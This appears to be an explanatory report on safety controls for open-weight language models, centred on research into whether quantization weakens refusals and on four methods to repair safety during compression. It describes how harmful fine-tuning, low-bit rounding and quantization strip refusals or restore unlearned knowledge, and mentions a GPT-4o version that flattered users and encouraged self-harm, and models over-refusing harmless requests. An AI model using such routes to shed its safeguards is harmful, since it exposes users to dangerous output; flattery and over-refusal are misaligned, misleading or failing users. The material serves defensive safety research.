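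It is also unclear whether developers will build safeguards into their models. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Developers mentioned choosing training data for safety in six families, reported tests of deliberate tampering in one, and mentioned tamper-resistant training in none. Some developers may have done more than they documented.

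Casper and colleagues leave removable filters out of their paper's scope, but they do not conclude that controls in conversion software are pointless. They say the strategies they omit may still be crucial, and they list quantization among the alterations researchers should study when testing a model's resistance to tampering.

The UK government's AI Security Institute takes a middle position in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. It agrees that users can trivially disable safeguards that sit outside the model, but still thinks these safeguards are useful against accidental harm and people without much skill, and as parts that other developers can build into their products. Its researchers rate filtering training data among the most important measures, along with audits in which testers have full access to the model and can try to alter it, though they describe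 these ratings as best guesses. Four of Casper's co-authors work at the institute, so the two positions differ mainly in emphasis.

Supporters of repair can draw their best reply from this middle position. Someone who downloads a 4-bit file because it fits on a laptop hasn't decided to remove any safeguards. If compression has weakened the model's refusals, that is an accident, and a control might prevent it even if a skilled person could remove that control. How useful such a control is depends on how much harm comes from accidents and casual misuse, and how much from determined people.

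Hosts can also apply controls that users can't remove. A company serving a model on its own machines can identify customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because people already had copies. For an open-weight model like Qwen4, a host's controls cover only its own customers, and a customer who dislikes the controls can switch hosts or download the model. The case for placing controls with hosts is strongest if most use of the largest models stays on rented machines.

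*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes putting safety controls in the chips instead. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models pushes their use into places nobody supervises and makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies. Gomes would keep the models available and build hardware that can prove what it is running, with limits on large jobs that lack such proof. The proposal also includes software safeguards, institutions and legal liability, because no single measure covers every threat.

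This depends on people replacing a great many existing chips and on governments agreeing how to use the new ones without spying on their owners, and Gomes acknowledges both difficulties. Casper and colleagues think a related idea, locking a model to particular secure hardware, would at best help safety only in niche applications.

### Keep the tools neutral and hold people to their own choices

llama.cpp's maintainers cannot know whether a file will end up in a counselling chatbot, a program that sorts security alerts or a research project on harmful text. This is one reason to leave behavioural rules out of general-purpose software. Another is the power that such rules would give to whoever writes them.

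Lee and colleagues are mainly concerned with power. They want the software around open-weight models to stay "portable, interoperable, and independently governable", so that users don't come to depend on one company's formats and defaults. Their proposals include an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission, public money for maintenance, and a duty on developers of large open models to supply tested code for running them. They do not discuss refusal tests, but their concern applies to those too. If llama.cpp loaded only files that passed a safety check, its maintainers, who now work for Hugging Face, would have a say in which models are easy to run. But developers who had to supply working code would have a better opportunity to test their models in the software that laptop users have.

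If the tools are neutral, someone else has to answer for harm. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026) argues that whoever controlled the relevant choice should be responsible. His example is Drupal, the free website-building software he founded. The Drupal project isn't responsible when somebody runs a fraudulent site with its code, but it does control how it handles security flaws, and has a policy for disclosing and fixing them.

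Buytaert also compares AI with road safety. Carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers pass a test, and bars can lose their licences, so each rule applies to whoever makes the decision it covers. For open-weight models, this would make developers responsible for testing and release, distributors for a file's origin and integrity, product builders for what the system is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse.

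The argument gives distributors much the same responsibility as supporters of signing want them to have, so it does not rule out every check. Buytaert does not discuss people who quantize models, but on the same principle, a repackager who chose a 2-bit recipe and unusual calibration data should answer for the damage those choices caused. The maintainers of llama.cpp would answer for its default settings and bugs. It therefore seems that a tool can be neutral while the people who use it bear a good deal of responsibility.

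A conversion tool may not be able to be neutral. Quantization requires deciding which errors are serious, and the usual measure gives no special weight to refusals. Wee and colleagues would say this choice affects safety. A supporter of neutrality could reply that the tool should offer several measures and let the repackager choose, but most people would presumably keep the default.

The principle also works best when someone with control and good intentions remains in the chain. When a person misuses a model alone on a laptop, everyone else who had any control acted much earlier. Buytaert accepts this limit for the gravest risks, since releasing the weights could be the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. He would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.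 As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level.

### Questions that divide the views

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom users should have. Much of it, though, turns on questions that evidence could help to settle:

1. **Does ordinary quantization weaken safe behaviour?** *Silent Alarm* (2026), which presents a way to measure how well models recognise danger, notes that compression can either weaken or strengthen refusals, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness. If serious damage is rare at 4 bits and above, there is much less reason to add tests and repairs to every conversion.
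2. **Can a repair during quantization restore what was lost?** It would have to work on the formats people download, with the data and computing power that a repackager has, and without making the model refuse harmless requests.
3. **Do distillation and merging offer similar opportunities?** Supporters of repair have concentrated on quantization. The same reasoning might apply wherever someone produces new parameters, or it might fail when the safe original is no longer available for comparison.
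4. **Can conversion introduce tampering, or reveal it?** A harmful change that appears only after quantization would get past tests of the original model. It would also survive a perfectly faithful conversion, which would weaken the case for relying on proof of origin.
5. **Can anyone prove that a converted file matches its source?** This requires conversions that other people can repeat exactly, and records that repackagers do not yet keep.
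6. **What can serving software check while a model is running?** If engines and hosts can catch harmful requests reliably, the condition of the file matters less, at least for people who use a host.
7. **Would users keep the controls, and who would pay for them?** Casper and colleagues emphasise how easily a user can remove a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's position depends on many people never trying.
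8. **Who would be legally responsible, and who would gain power?** Buytaert's principle needs laws that reach the people who make each choice. The concern about gatekeepers depends on how easily users could move to another tool or hub if they disliked a check.

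## Does quantization weaken safe behaviour?

Ordinary quantization sometimes weakens a model's refusals badly, but more often it raises or lowers the refusal rate by a few percentage points. Researchers who have measured the effect disagree about which outcome is typical, partly because they quantized different models in different ways and counted refusals differently.

### Rounding or retraining

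Chen and colleagues reported some of the largest losses of safe behaviour. They compressed two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and gave them harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set. At full precision, the attack success rate (the share of prompts on which a model shows the unwanted behaviour) was 0.3 per cent for Llama and 9.2 per cent for Gemma.

Three of their four methods train the model as part of compressing it. AQLM fine-tunes after rounding, LLM-QAT trains all the parameters while simulating the rounding, and QLoRA trains a small adapter on top of the rounded model. Llama's attack success rate depended heavily on the training examples:

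| Method | 8 bits, harmless examples | 4 bits, harmless examples | 4 bits, ten openly harmful examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 85.3% |

Even the harmless examples seem to have made the models much less safe. The training is a likelier cause than the rounding, because rounding errors at 8 bits are about a sixteenth of the size of those at 4 bits, yet the 8-bit versions were hardly any safer. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the full-precision Llama on ten openly harmful examples, without quantizing it, its rate rose to 50 per cent.

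*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which some models were fine-tuned on answers they had generated themselves. The procedure was the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, but the content was not new. Their safety declined much less than that of models fine-tuned on new material.

These results therefore reveal little about the calibration data behind a typical GGUF file, because llama.cpp does not train the model on that text.

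Chen and colleagues' fourth method, AWQ, involves no such training. Their main table gives Llama an attack success rate of 42.4 per cent after 4-bit AWQ, but this is not directly comparable with the 0.3 per cent figure. They measured it under varied sampling settings, where the full-precision model already scored between 18 and 30 per cent. At each setting, 4-bit AWQ raised the rate by between 4.5 and 17.3 points for Llama, and between 5.7 and 7.5 for Gemma, which is still a substantial loss of safety. AWQ at 8 bits did nearly as much harm, which is hard to reconcile with other researchers' 8-bit results.

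### Methods that only round

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found much smaller changes. The researchers applied five methods to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On one English set of harmful prompts, the attack success rate was between 1 point lower and 2.7 points higher than at full precision, excluding one combination that produced only nonsense.

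Kadadekar's comparison of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, suggests that the format matters a great deal. The changes below are those that an AI judge recorded:

| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusals, either way (points) | Versions Kadadekar rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GGUF, 8 bits (Q8_0) | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 6 bits (Q6_K) | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GGUF, 5 bits (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
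| GGUF, 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| GGUF, 3 bits (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2 bits (Q2_K) | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all use about 4 bits, so the number of bits cannot explain the gap between them. No single method is reliably the safest, either. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. At 4 bits, QUIK left Llama's share of safe answers at 93 per cent but cut Mistral's from 85 to 76 per cent. AWQ was the best of the three 4-bit methods for Mistral, lowering its share by less than 2 points, but it lowered Llama's by almost 4.

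Some compressed models become more cautious. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier work in which moderate compression made models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found shifts in both directions among three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 400 jailbreak prompts, a 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 per cent, down from 45.0 per cent at full precision. It also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

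Qwen2.5 3B showed no clear change on those prompts. In another test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, and the 4-bit version produced harmful content for 24.2 per cent of requests, up from 18.0 per cent. The third model, Qwen3 4B, did not change significantly in either test.

Kaya then checked whether any change to the weights of the same size would have had the same effect. Rounding adds an error, E, to the original weights, W, so the compressed model has weights W + E. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.42 became 0.40, so its E is −0.02. Kaya built models with weights W + aE for several values of a. With a = ½ that weight would be 0.41, and with a = −1 it would be 0.44, an equally large error in the opposite direction.

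Compliance changed roughly in proportion to a, rising 4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5 and falling 7.2 points per unit for Llama. With a = −1, the estimated shifts changed sign, though neither was statistically clear by itself. Kaya also shuffled the errors among neighbouring weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same size. Compliance shifted in different directions across these versions, and the average shift was close to zero.

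Whether quantization weakens or strengthens safe behaviour therefore seems to depend on exactly how the software rounded the weights, and two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. This may help explain why studies conflict even when they test the same model and method. After 4-bit GPTQ, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 21 percentage points in Kadadekar's test, but its compliance rate on jailbreaks fell by 5 points in Kaya's. The two tests used different prompts as well as different software, so rounding is probably not the whole explanation.

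Random sampling of the calibration text may also contribute. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared GPTQ with AWQ on ordinary accuracy tests. Drawing a different random sample from the same calibration text reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons.

Q4_K_M also did well in Kaya's study, with no significant shift in either of the two models that had shifted under the other software. Kaya made those files without calibration data, but many repackagers use it.

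### Size, bits and language

Quantization appears to weaken refusals more in small models. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ cut the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B by 62 and 68 points, that of Llama 3.2 3B by 23 and 21, and that of Mistral 7B by 16 and 12. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but larger models plausibly tolerate rounding errors better. None of these studies measured safety in a model above 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for a model the size of Qwen4 is only indirect. Singh's data include models of up to 405 billion parameters, but cover accuracy rather than refusals.

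Researchers agree more about the effects of very low precision. Human reviewers working with Kharinaev and colleagues judged 7.4 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers unsafe at full precision and 13.5 per cent after quantization with one 2-bit method. The share of garbled answers also rose, from 0.7 to 6.3 per cent. A 2-bit method can still do better than a poor 4-bit one, as AQLM did in the same study.

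Kaya found no significant shift in any model at 8 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues found that FP8, a newer format that stores weights as 8-bit floating-point numbers, stayed within about 2.5 points of full precision on all their safety tests. MXFP4, a related 4-bit format, is less predictable. In Kaya's tests, MXFP4 lowered Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by 16 points and left Qwen2.5's response to a compliant opening almost unchanged.

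Testing only in English can hide safety losses in other languages. Al Hakim and colleagues gave each model the same harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. After GPTQ quantization, Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe replies fell from 83 to 79 per cent in English, 15 to 7 in Korean and 32 to 15 in Arabic. Qwen2.5 7B's share barely changed in English but fell by about 7 percentage points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. Nonsensical replies did not count as safe, so part of the loss may come from the models getting worse at those languages.

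### What counts as a refusal

The scoring method can change the result more than quantization does. Searching replies for typical refusal phrases is quick but crude. For one Mistral 7B file at Q4_K_M, Kadadekar's phrase search and AI judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart.

AI judges also make mistakes. Kaya labelled 800 of the replies by hand and estimated that 38 per cent of Qwen2.5's replies contained harmful content, compared with the judge's figure of 21 per cent. Many replies had reached the length limit just as the model began to comply, and the judge tended to mark those as harmless. By the human labels, 4-bit quantization increased the rate of harmful replies by 19.4 percentage points, rather than the 6.2 points found using the judge, though the margin of error ran from 6 to 33 points.

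Automatic classifiers can score a broken model as unsafe. Gemma 7B compressed with SmoothQuant, the combination that Al Hakim and colleagues left out, gave only invalid or irrelevant replies, but the classifiers recorded an attack success rate of 100 per cent.

Multiple-choice tests can entirely miss a loss of refusals, because they measure whether a model can identify the safe answer. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a copy of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had been deliberately removed. It scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, a popular multiple-choice test, the same as the original. But human reviewers judged only 59 per cent of its written answers safe, compared with 91 per cent for the original.

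If a repackager finds one request that the original model refused and the compressed copy answered, that is weak evidence that quantization made the model less safe. In Kaya's study, 8-bit versions got a different verdict than the full-precision model did on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, but the overall rates hardly changed.

### Why perplexity and reconstruction error miss the change

People who compress models often check perplexity instead, because it needs no judge. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)), and lower is better. This average weights every token equally, but a refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of the reply.

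Suppose a model gives a 55 per cent chance to a word that opens a refusal and 45 per cent to one that opens a compliant answer, and always picks the likelier word. If rounding swaps the two figures, the model stops refusing. The log-probability of the refusing word falls by only 0.2, which would raise perplexity over a 1,000-token sample by about 0.02 per cent.

With half the usual rounding error, Llama's average log-probability changed by 0.005 per token in Kaya's experiments, or about half a per cent in perplexity. At that same level of error, its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

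Reconstruction error measures how much quantization changes a layer's outputs. It is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs before and after quantization, ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖², where W is the layer's weights, X is the activations entering the layer, and Q is rounding. The error depends on the text that produced X. Wee and colleagues used 128 passages from Wikipedia, which presumably contained few requests that a model ought to refuse.

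Their results for Llama 3.1 8B also show that better (lower) perplexity can accompany worse safety. The version from before safety training had a perplexity of 6.1, compared with 7.2 for the finished chat model, so a quantized copy that drifted back towards the earlier version might look like an improvement. In one comparison of four 4-bit versions, the safest had neither the lowest reconstruction error nor the lowest perplexity. But the safety scores came from SafetyBench, so they are better evidence about safety knowledge than about refusals.

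Accuracy scores hide changes in a similar way, because new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons and found that the typical share of individual answers that changed was about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline, yet in 128 of those it got different questions right.

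### Unlearned information can return

Some developers use a process called unlearning to try to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, from a trained model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods designed also to preserve the model's general ability, models retained an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization. In one case the figure rose from 13 to 89 per cent.

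Zhang and colleagues think this happens because unlearning usually changes the weights very little, since larger changes would damage the model's other abilities. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.41, the 4-bit scheme in the earlier example gives both values the code 4 and restores both as 0.40. The compressed model ends up close to what it would have been without unlearning. Making larger changes helped the unlearning survive rounding, but the results were very sensitive to the training settings.

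A safeguard added before conversion may disappear if it consists of many small changes to the weights, even when everyone involved is honest and the conversion is accurate. Refusals usually survive 4-bit rounding far better, at least in the GGUF files that Kadadekar and Kaya tested. Filtering the training data should avoid the problem, because rounding can't restore material the model never learned. A developer who relies on unlearning should test the quantized versions before release, because good results at full precision are little evidence of how the 4-bit file will behave.

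### When a safety test is worth its cost

The cost depends on how small a change the tester wants to rule out. Singh gives a formula for the number of prompts, n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ m², where d is the share of prompts on which the two versions get different verdicts and m is the largest acceptable difference. It gives an 80 per cent chance of confirming that two versions are equivalent if they really are. (Of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited, none had stated such a limit in advance.)

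In Kaya's tests, Q4_K_M changed the verdict on up to 15.8 per cent of prompts. At that rate, ruling out a 5-point change requires 391 prompts, and ruling out a 2-point change requires 2,443. Generating 391 short replies from both versions of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 40 minutes at the speeds llama.cpp's developers measured, not counting scoring.

The test takes little work for a repackager whose file thousands of people will download, and it is probably worthwhile even for Q4_K_M, where serious losses of safe behaviour look uncommon. The case for testing is much stronger for AWQ and GPTQ versions, for anything below 4 bits, for models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, and for methods that train the model while compressing it. Someone making a private 8-bit copy can reasonably skip the test.

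The test has to use the file that people will download, since another publisher's file with the same preset may contain different rounding errors. It should include the languages the model's users speak and some harmless requests, to check whether the model has started refusing too much. A person should also read some of the replies, particularly those that end at the length limit.

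## Repairing safety during quantization

If a compressed model fails a safety test, the repackager can often fix the problem by using more bits or another format. Repairing safety during quantization makes more sense when there isn't enough memory for that, or when the model had stopped refusing harmful requests before compression.

Researchers have proposed four main ways to repair safety during quantization. Q-resafe (Chen et al.) trains the quantized model to answer more like the original. The contrastive alignment loss (Wee et al.) changes the objective that the quantization software optimizes. Critical weight protection (Al Hakim et al.) leaves selected weights at 16 bits. Q-realign (Tan et al.) adjusts the rounding so that the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones again. All four address accidental damage, while defences such as *ReQOR* (2026) address deliberately planted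 behaviour.

| Method | What the repairer needs | Parameters in models tested | Added time or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | The original model or another trusted one; prompts | 7 billion | 1.2 GPU-hours |
| Contrastive alignment loss | The chat model and its version from before safety training; 128 ordinary passages | 7 to 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| Critical weight protection | 128 examples from each of four data sets | 7 to 8 billion | Up to 7.2 extra bits per weight |
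| Q-realign | The model from before fine-tuning; several hundred harmful and harmless requests | 7 to 9 billion | 40 minutes on a fast gaming card, 1.4 hours on an older workstation card |

The repair methods' safety scores can't be ranked against each other. In *SafeTune*, a paper describing a software library of repair methods, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers typically test a repair on their own damaged model and score it with their own judge.

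### Q-resafe: training the quantized model

Q-resafe starts with a model that has already been quantized and the original version of that model. Both generate responses to the same prompts, and the method treats the original's response as the better one in each pair, so nobody has to label the pairs. If the original is unavailable, Chen and colleagues suggest using another well-aligned model.

The method then trains the quantized model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard technique for learning from preferred answers. For a better answer a and a worse answer b, the loss is

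−log σ(β[log(P(a)/P₀(a)) − log(P(b)/P₀(b))])

P is an answer's probability under the model being repaired, P₀ is its probability before the repair, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

To limit side effects, Q-resafe changes only the weights that seem to matter most. It scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error on the calibration answers changes with that weight. A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.008, ahead of a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.05, which scores 0.005. The method repeats this selection every 1,000 training steps. It rounds its corrections to low precision and adds them to the quantized weights.

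The results for a 4-bit Llama 2 7B depend on how many weights the repair may change. MT-Bench is a test of conversation quality, scored out of 10:

| Share of weights open to change | Attack success rate | GPU-hours | MT-Bench |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| All | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

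Chen and colleagues justify the selection by citing findings that a model's abilities depend on a small fraction of its weights. But by default they select 60 per cent of the weights, and a repair limited to 20 per cent left a good deal of damage. Seth and colleagues cite other researchers who dispute whether safety can be separated from general ability in the weights. The selection is useful mainly because it saves time. The same preference training without selection gave nearly identical safety but took 3.8 GPU-hours on one quantized model and 9.6 on another.

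The prompts used for these results came from UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations. Copying the original model's answers to ordinary questions was apparently enough to restore most refusals, so the repair may not require a collection of dangerous requests.

Much of the damage in these tests came from retraining, but Q-resafe also helped with three formats that use rounding without retraining. With one of these, 4-bit NF4, the attack success rate fell from 23.9 to 5.5 per cent. At 2 bits the repaired model still had a rate of 12.4 per cent, so the method can't fully compensate for very low precision.

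### The contrastive alignment loss: changing the goal

Wee and colleagues intervene before the rounding. If the software multiplies a layer's weights W by a matrix T, and the activations X by the inverse of T, the layer's output stays the same, because (WT)(T⁻¹X) = WX. The numbers to be rounded are different, however, and a well-chosen T makes the rounding less harmful. Other methods choose T to keep the overall error small. Wee and colleagues choose it by comparing the quantized copy, Q, with the chat model, C, and the base model from before safety training, B:

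loss = D(C‖Q) − α × D(B‖Q)

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far model Q's next-token probabilities diverge from model P's. The first term pulls the copy towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the base model. To reduce noise, the first term covers only the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the chat model, and the second covers the 500 on which the chat and base models disagree most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

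Suppose the chat model gives an 80 per cent chance to a word that opens a refusal and 20 per cent to one that opens a compliant answer, while the base model gives them 30 and 70 per cent. A copy that gives the refusal 70 per cent has a loss of −0.23, and one that gives it 50 per cent has a loss of 0.13. Lower is better, so the software correctly ranks the first copy higher.

A copy that exactly matches the chat model has a loss of −0.44, but one that gives the refusal a 90 per cent probability has a lower loss, −0.73. The formula can therefore reward a copy for refusing more than the original did. Wee and colleagues argue that an exact match is the best possible result when α is 1, but in this example the 90 per cent copy still has the lower loss. In practice, T affects the answers only through the rounding, which limits how far the copy can drift. The choice of tokens also helps. With α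 at 1, two less selective versions of the loss made Llama 3.1 8B unusable, with perplexities above 69,000, compared with 8.4 for the chosen version.

The gains were modest. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 at full precision, 57.5 after the best existing 4-bit method and 60.1 with the new loss function, which recovered about half of the points lost to quantization. The gain was 0.8 points for Llama 2 7B and 0.3 for Qwen2 7B, and average accuracy on eleven ordinary tasks fell slightly for both models. Wee and colleagues also tested Qwen2 7B on harmful requests, and their quantized version had a lower attack success rate than the other quantized versions.

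Even the 2.6-point gain for Llama 3.1 may be partly luck. Wee and colleagues compared values of α on the same model and test they used to measure the gain, and the safety score was 58.7 at α = 0.2, 58.1 at 0.5, 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1. A trial on a model and test not used to choose α would be more convincing.

### Critical weight protection: leaving some weights alone

Al Hakim and colleagues do not train anything. They measure how sensitive the model's error is to each weight, first on AdvBench's harmful requests and then on ordinary instructions, and give the weight a score:

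safety score = sensitivity on safety data − β × sensitivity on general data

Sensitivity is the average squared gradient, and β is normally 1. A weight with a sensitivity of 0.09 for safety and 0.02 for everything else therefore scores 0.07. A weight with 0.30 for safety and 0.35 for everything else scores −0.05, even though it matters more to safety than the first weight does. Al Hakim and colleagues add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60 per cent of weights at 16 bits and quantize the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

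This uses a lot of memory, because storing 60 per cent of the weights at 16 bits and 40 per cent at 4 bits takes an average of 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the scales and a record of which weights are stored at which precision. An ordinary 8-bit copy is smaller, and most researchers have found that 8-bit copies lose hardly any safety. Keeping only 20 per cent of the weights at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. At that setting, Llama 3.1 8B answered 4.8 per cent of one set of harmful requests, compared with 6.1 per cent at full precision, but its SafetyBench score fell by nearly 3 points. The 6-bit GGUF files in Kadadekar's study were about as small and preserved refusals without any special treatment.

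Chen and colleagues had already used much the same idea for AWQ, keeping important weights at 16 bits instead of training the model. This brought the attack success rate of the 4-bit Llama 2 to within 1.3 points of the full-precision model's at every sampling setting they tried.

It is unclear which way of choosing the weights is better. Al Hakim and colleagues compared their score for choosing weights with Q-resafe's on Llama 3.1 8B. Their score gave a lower attack success rate on one set of harmful requests (7.3 against 8.3 per cent) and a higher rate on another (4.3 against 3.8 per cent).

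Protecting whole arrays instead of individual weights may still be useful. GGUF stores each array in a single number type, so a 4-bit array can't contain individual 16-bit weights. But repackagers such as bartowski already keep some arrays at higher precision to preserve quality, and they could choose those arrays partly by their effect on refusals.

### Q-realign: repairing a fine-tuned model

Tan and colleagues start with a different problem, a model that lost its refusals because its fine-tuning data included harmful examples.

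The researchers looked for the cause in the model's activations. In the original Llama 2 7B Chat, harmful and harmless requests produced clearly different activations in the middle and later layers. When they turned activations from about the twentieth layer onwards directly into text, the model refused nearly every harmful request. After fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, the two sets of activations overlapped, and even text produced from layer 30 was a refusal less than 20 per cent of the time.

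Q-realign tries to pull the groups apart again while it quantizes the model. One of the paper's examples runs as follows:

1. **Damage.** Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with harmful examples making up 10 per cent of the data. Its harmful score, the paper's name for the attack success rate, rose from 0 to 44.23.
2. **Learning the boundary.** They went back to the original chat model and ran 500 harmless and 500 harmful requests through it. For each layer they fitted a simple classifier, or probe, which computes p·h + b from the layer's activations h. The numbers p and b are chosen so that a positive result indicates a harmful request. The probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time at every layer. Fitting them takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the same probes work for any model fine-tuned from that original.
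3. **Calibration.** They ran 150 harmful and 50 harmless requests through the fine-tuned model.
4. **Adjusting each layer.** The software learned two kinds of setting for each layer: scales that shift size between weights and activations, and limits beyond which it clips large weights. For harmless requests, it minimised the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after quantization, to preserve ordinary answers. For harmful ones, it minimised λ log(1 + exp(−(p·ĥ + b))), where ĥ is the quantized activations and λ sets the weight given to safety. If the probe's result is −2, on the harmless side, the logarithm is 2.13. Moving it to +3 cuts that to 0.05.
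5. **Rounding.** The software stored the weights at 4 bits using the learned settings and left the activations at 16 bits.

The repaired 4-bit model had a harmful score of 13.63. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 45.36 per cent, down from 48.30 for the fine-tuned model. Part of that loss may come from 4-bit rounding rather than the repair, because the fine-tuned model was not quantized.

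| Version of Llama 2 7B Chat | Harmful score | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned on harmless data only | 3.07 | 48.38% |
| Fine-tuned with 10% harmful data | 44.23 | 48.30% |
| Repaired, 8-bit weights and activations | 8.65 | 47.77% |
| Repaired, 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 13.63 | 45.36% |
| Repaired, 4-bit weights and activations | 2.88 | 28.36% |

The repair removed about 70 per cent of the harmful answers, but the 4-bit model still gave far more than a model fine-tuned on clean data. At 8 bits, the method also worked well on two other models fine-tuned in the same way. The harmful score fell from 67.11 to 4.02 for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.38 to 5.78 for Qwen2.5 7B, while accuracy fell by about 2 points.

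An alternative method leaves safety instructions out of the prompts during fine-tuning and adds them when the model is in use. It achieved almost as much as the 4-bit repair, cutting the unquantized Llama's harmful score to 15.00 with no extra GPU time. A company could try this method first, although anyone who controls the prompt can delete the instructions.

Q-realign needs little memory because it works on one layer at a time. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took 7 gigabytes, compared with 28 for fine-tuning it. Tan and colleagues say a single gaming graphics card could handle a 30-billion-parameter model.

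### Who chooses what counts as safe

In Q-realign, the repairer's list of harmful requests determines what the probes treat as harmful. Tan and colleagues used BeaverTails, a public data set, but someone could presumably use questions about a political party instead and produce a model that avoids the subject.

Q-resafe and the contrastive loss both use the developer's own model as the standard for repair, so the person converting the file does not have to write new rules. Both methods also copy whatever the developer got wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest using another company's model if the original is missing, but the person making the repair must then choose whose rules to follow.

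None of the four papers tests what happens when different people choose the safety data. Al Hakim and colleagues came closest with an experiment on fairness. When they reversed their score to protect the weights that mattered least to fairness, the quantized copy was less fair than one made with ordinary AWQ. The outcome depends on what the repairer chooses to protect. Publishing the prompts and the reference model would at least let other people see that choice.

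### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, and a model that produces nonsense can too. When Tan and colleagues calibrated with harmful requests alone, the harmful score dropped sharply because the answers had become incoherent. The 2.88 in the table above has the same explanation, since the model's accuracy had fallen to 28 per cent on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25.

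All four papers therefore report some measure of general ability, which is enough to detect a broken model. It may not detect an overcautious one, because ordinary test questions seldom sound dangerous. For this reason, Seth and colleagues separately score refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. Kaya also tested 460 harmless prompts and found that one 4-bit Llama had become more cautious. None of the four repair papers reports a comparable test.

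The omission matters most for critical weight protection, because some of its results look too good. On a set of harmful requests in Korean, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies 15 per cent of the time at full precision, 10 per cent after AWQ and 66 per cent with protected weights. In Arabic the figures were 32, 25 and 89 per cent. Keeping weights at their original values should make the quantized model behave more like the original, which was not safe in these languages.

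Kaya's experiments suggest one possible reason: changing the pattern of rounding errors can raise or lower the refusal rate, though the shifts in those experiments were much smaller. The protected copy may simply refuse far more requests of every kind in Korean and Arabic. It did well on general questions in English, where a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's 74 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent at full precision. Testing it on a few hundred harmless requests in Korean and Arabic would help show whether it refuses those too.

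### Small models, large models and GGUF

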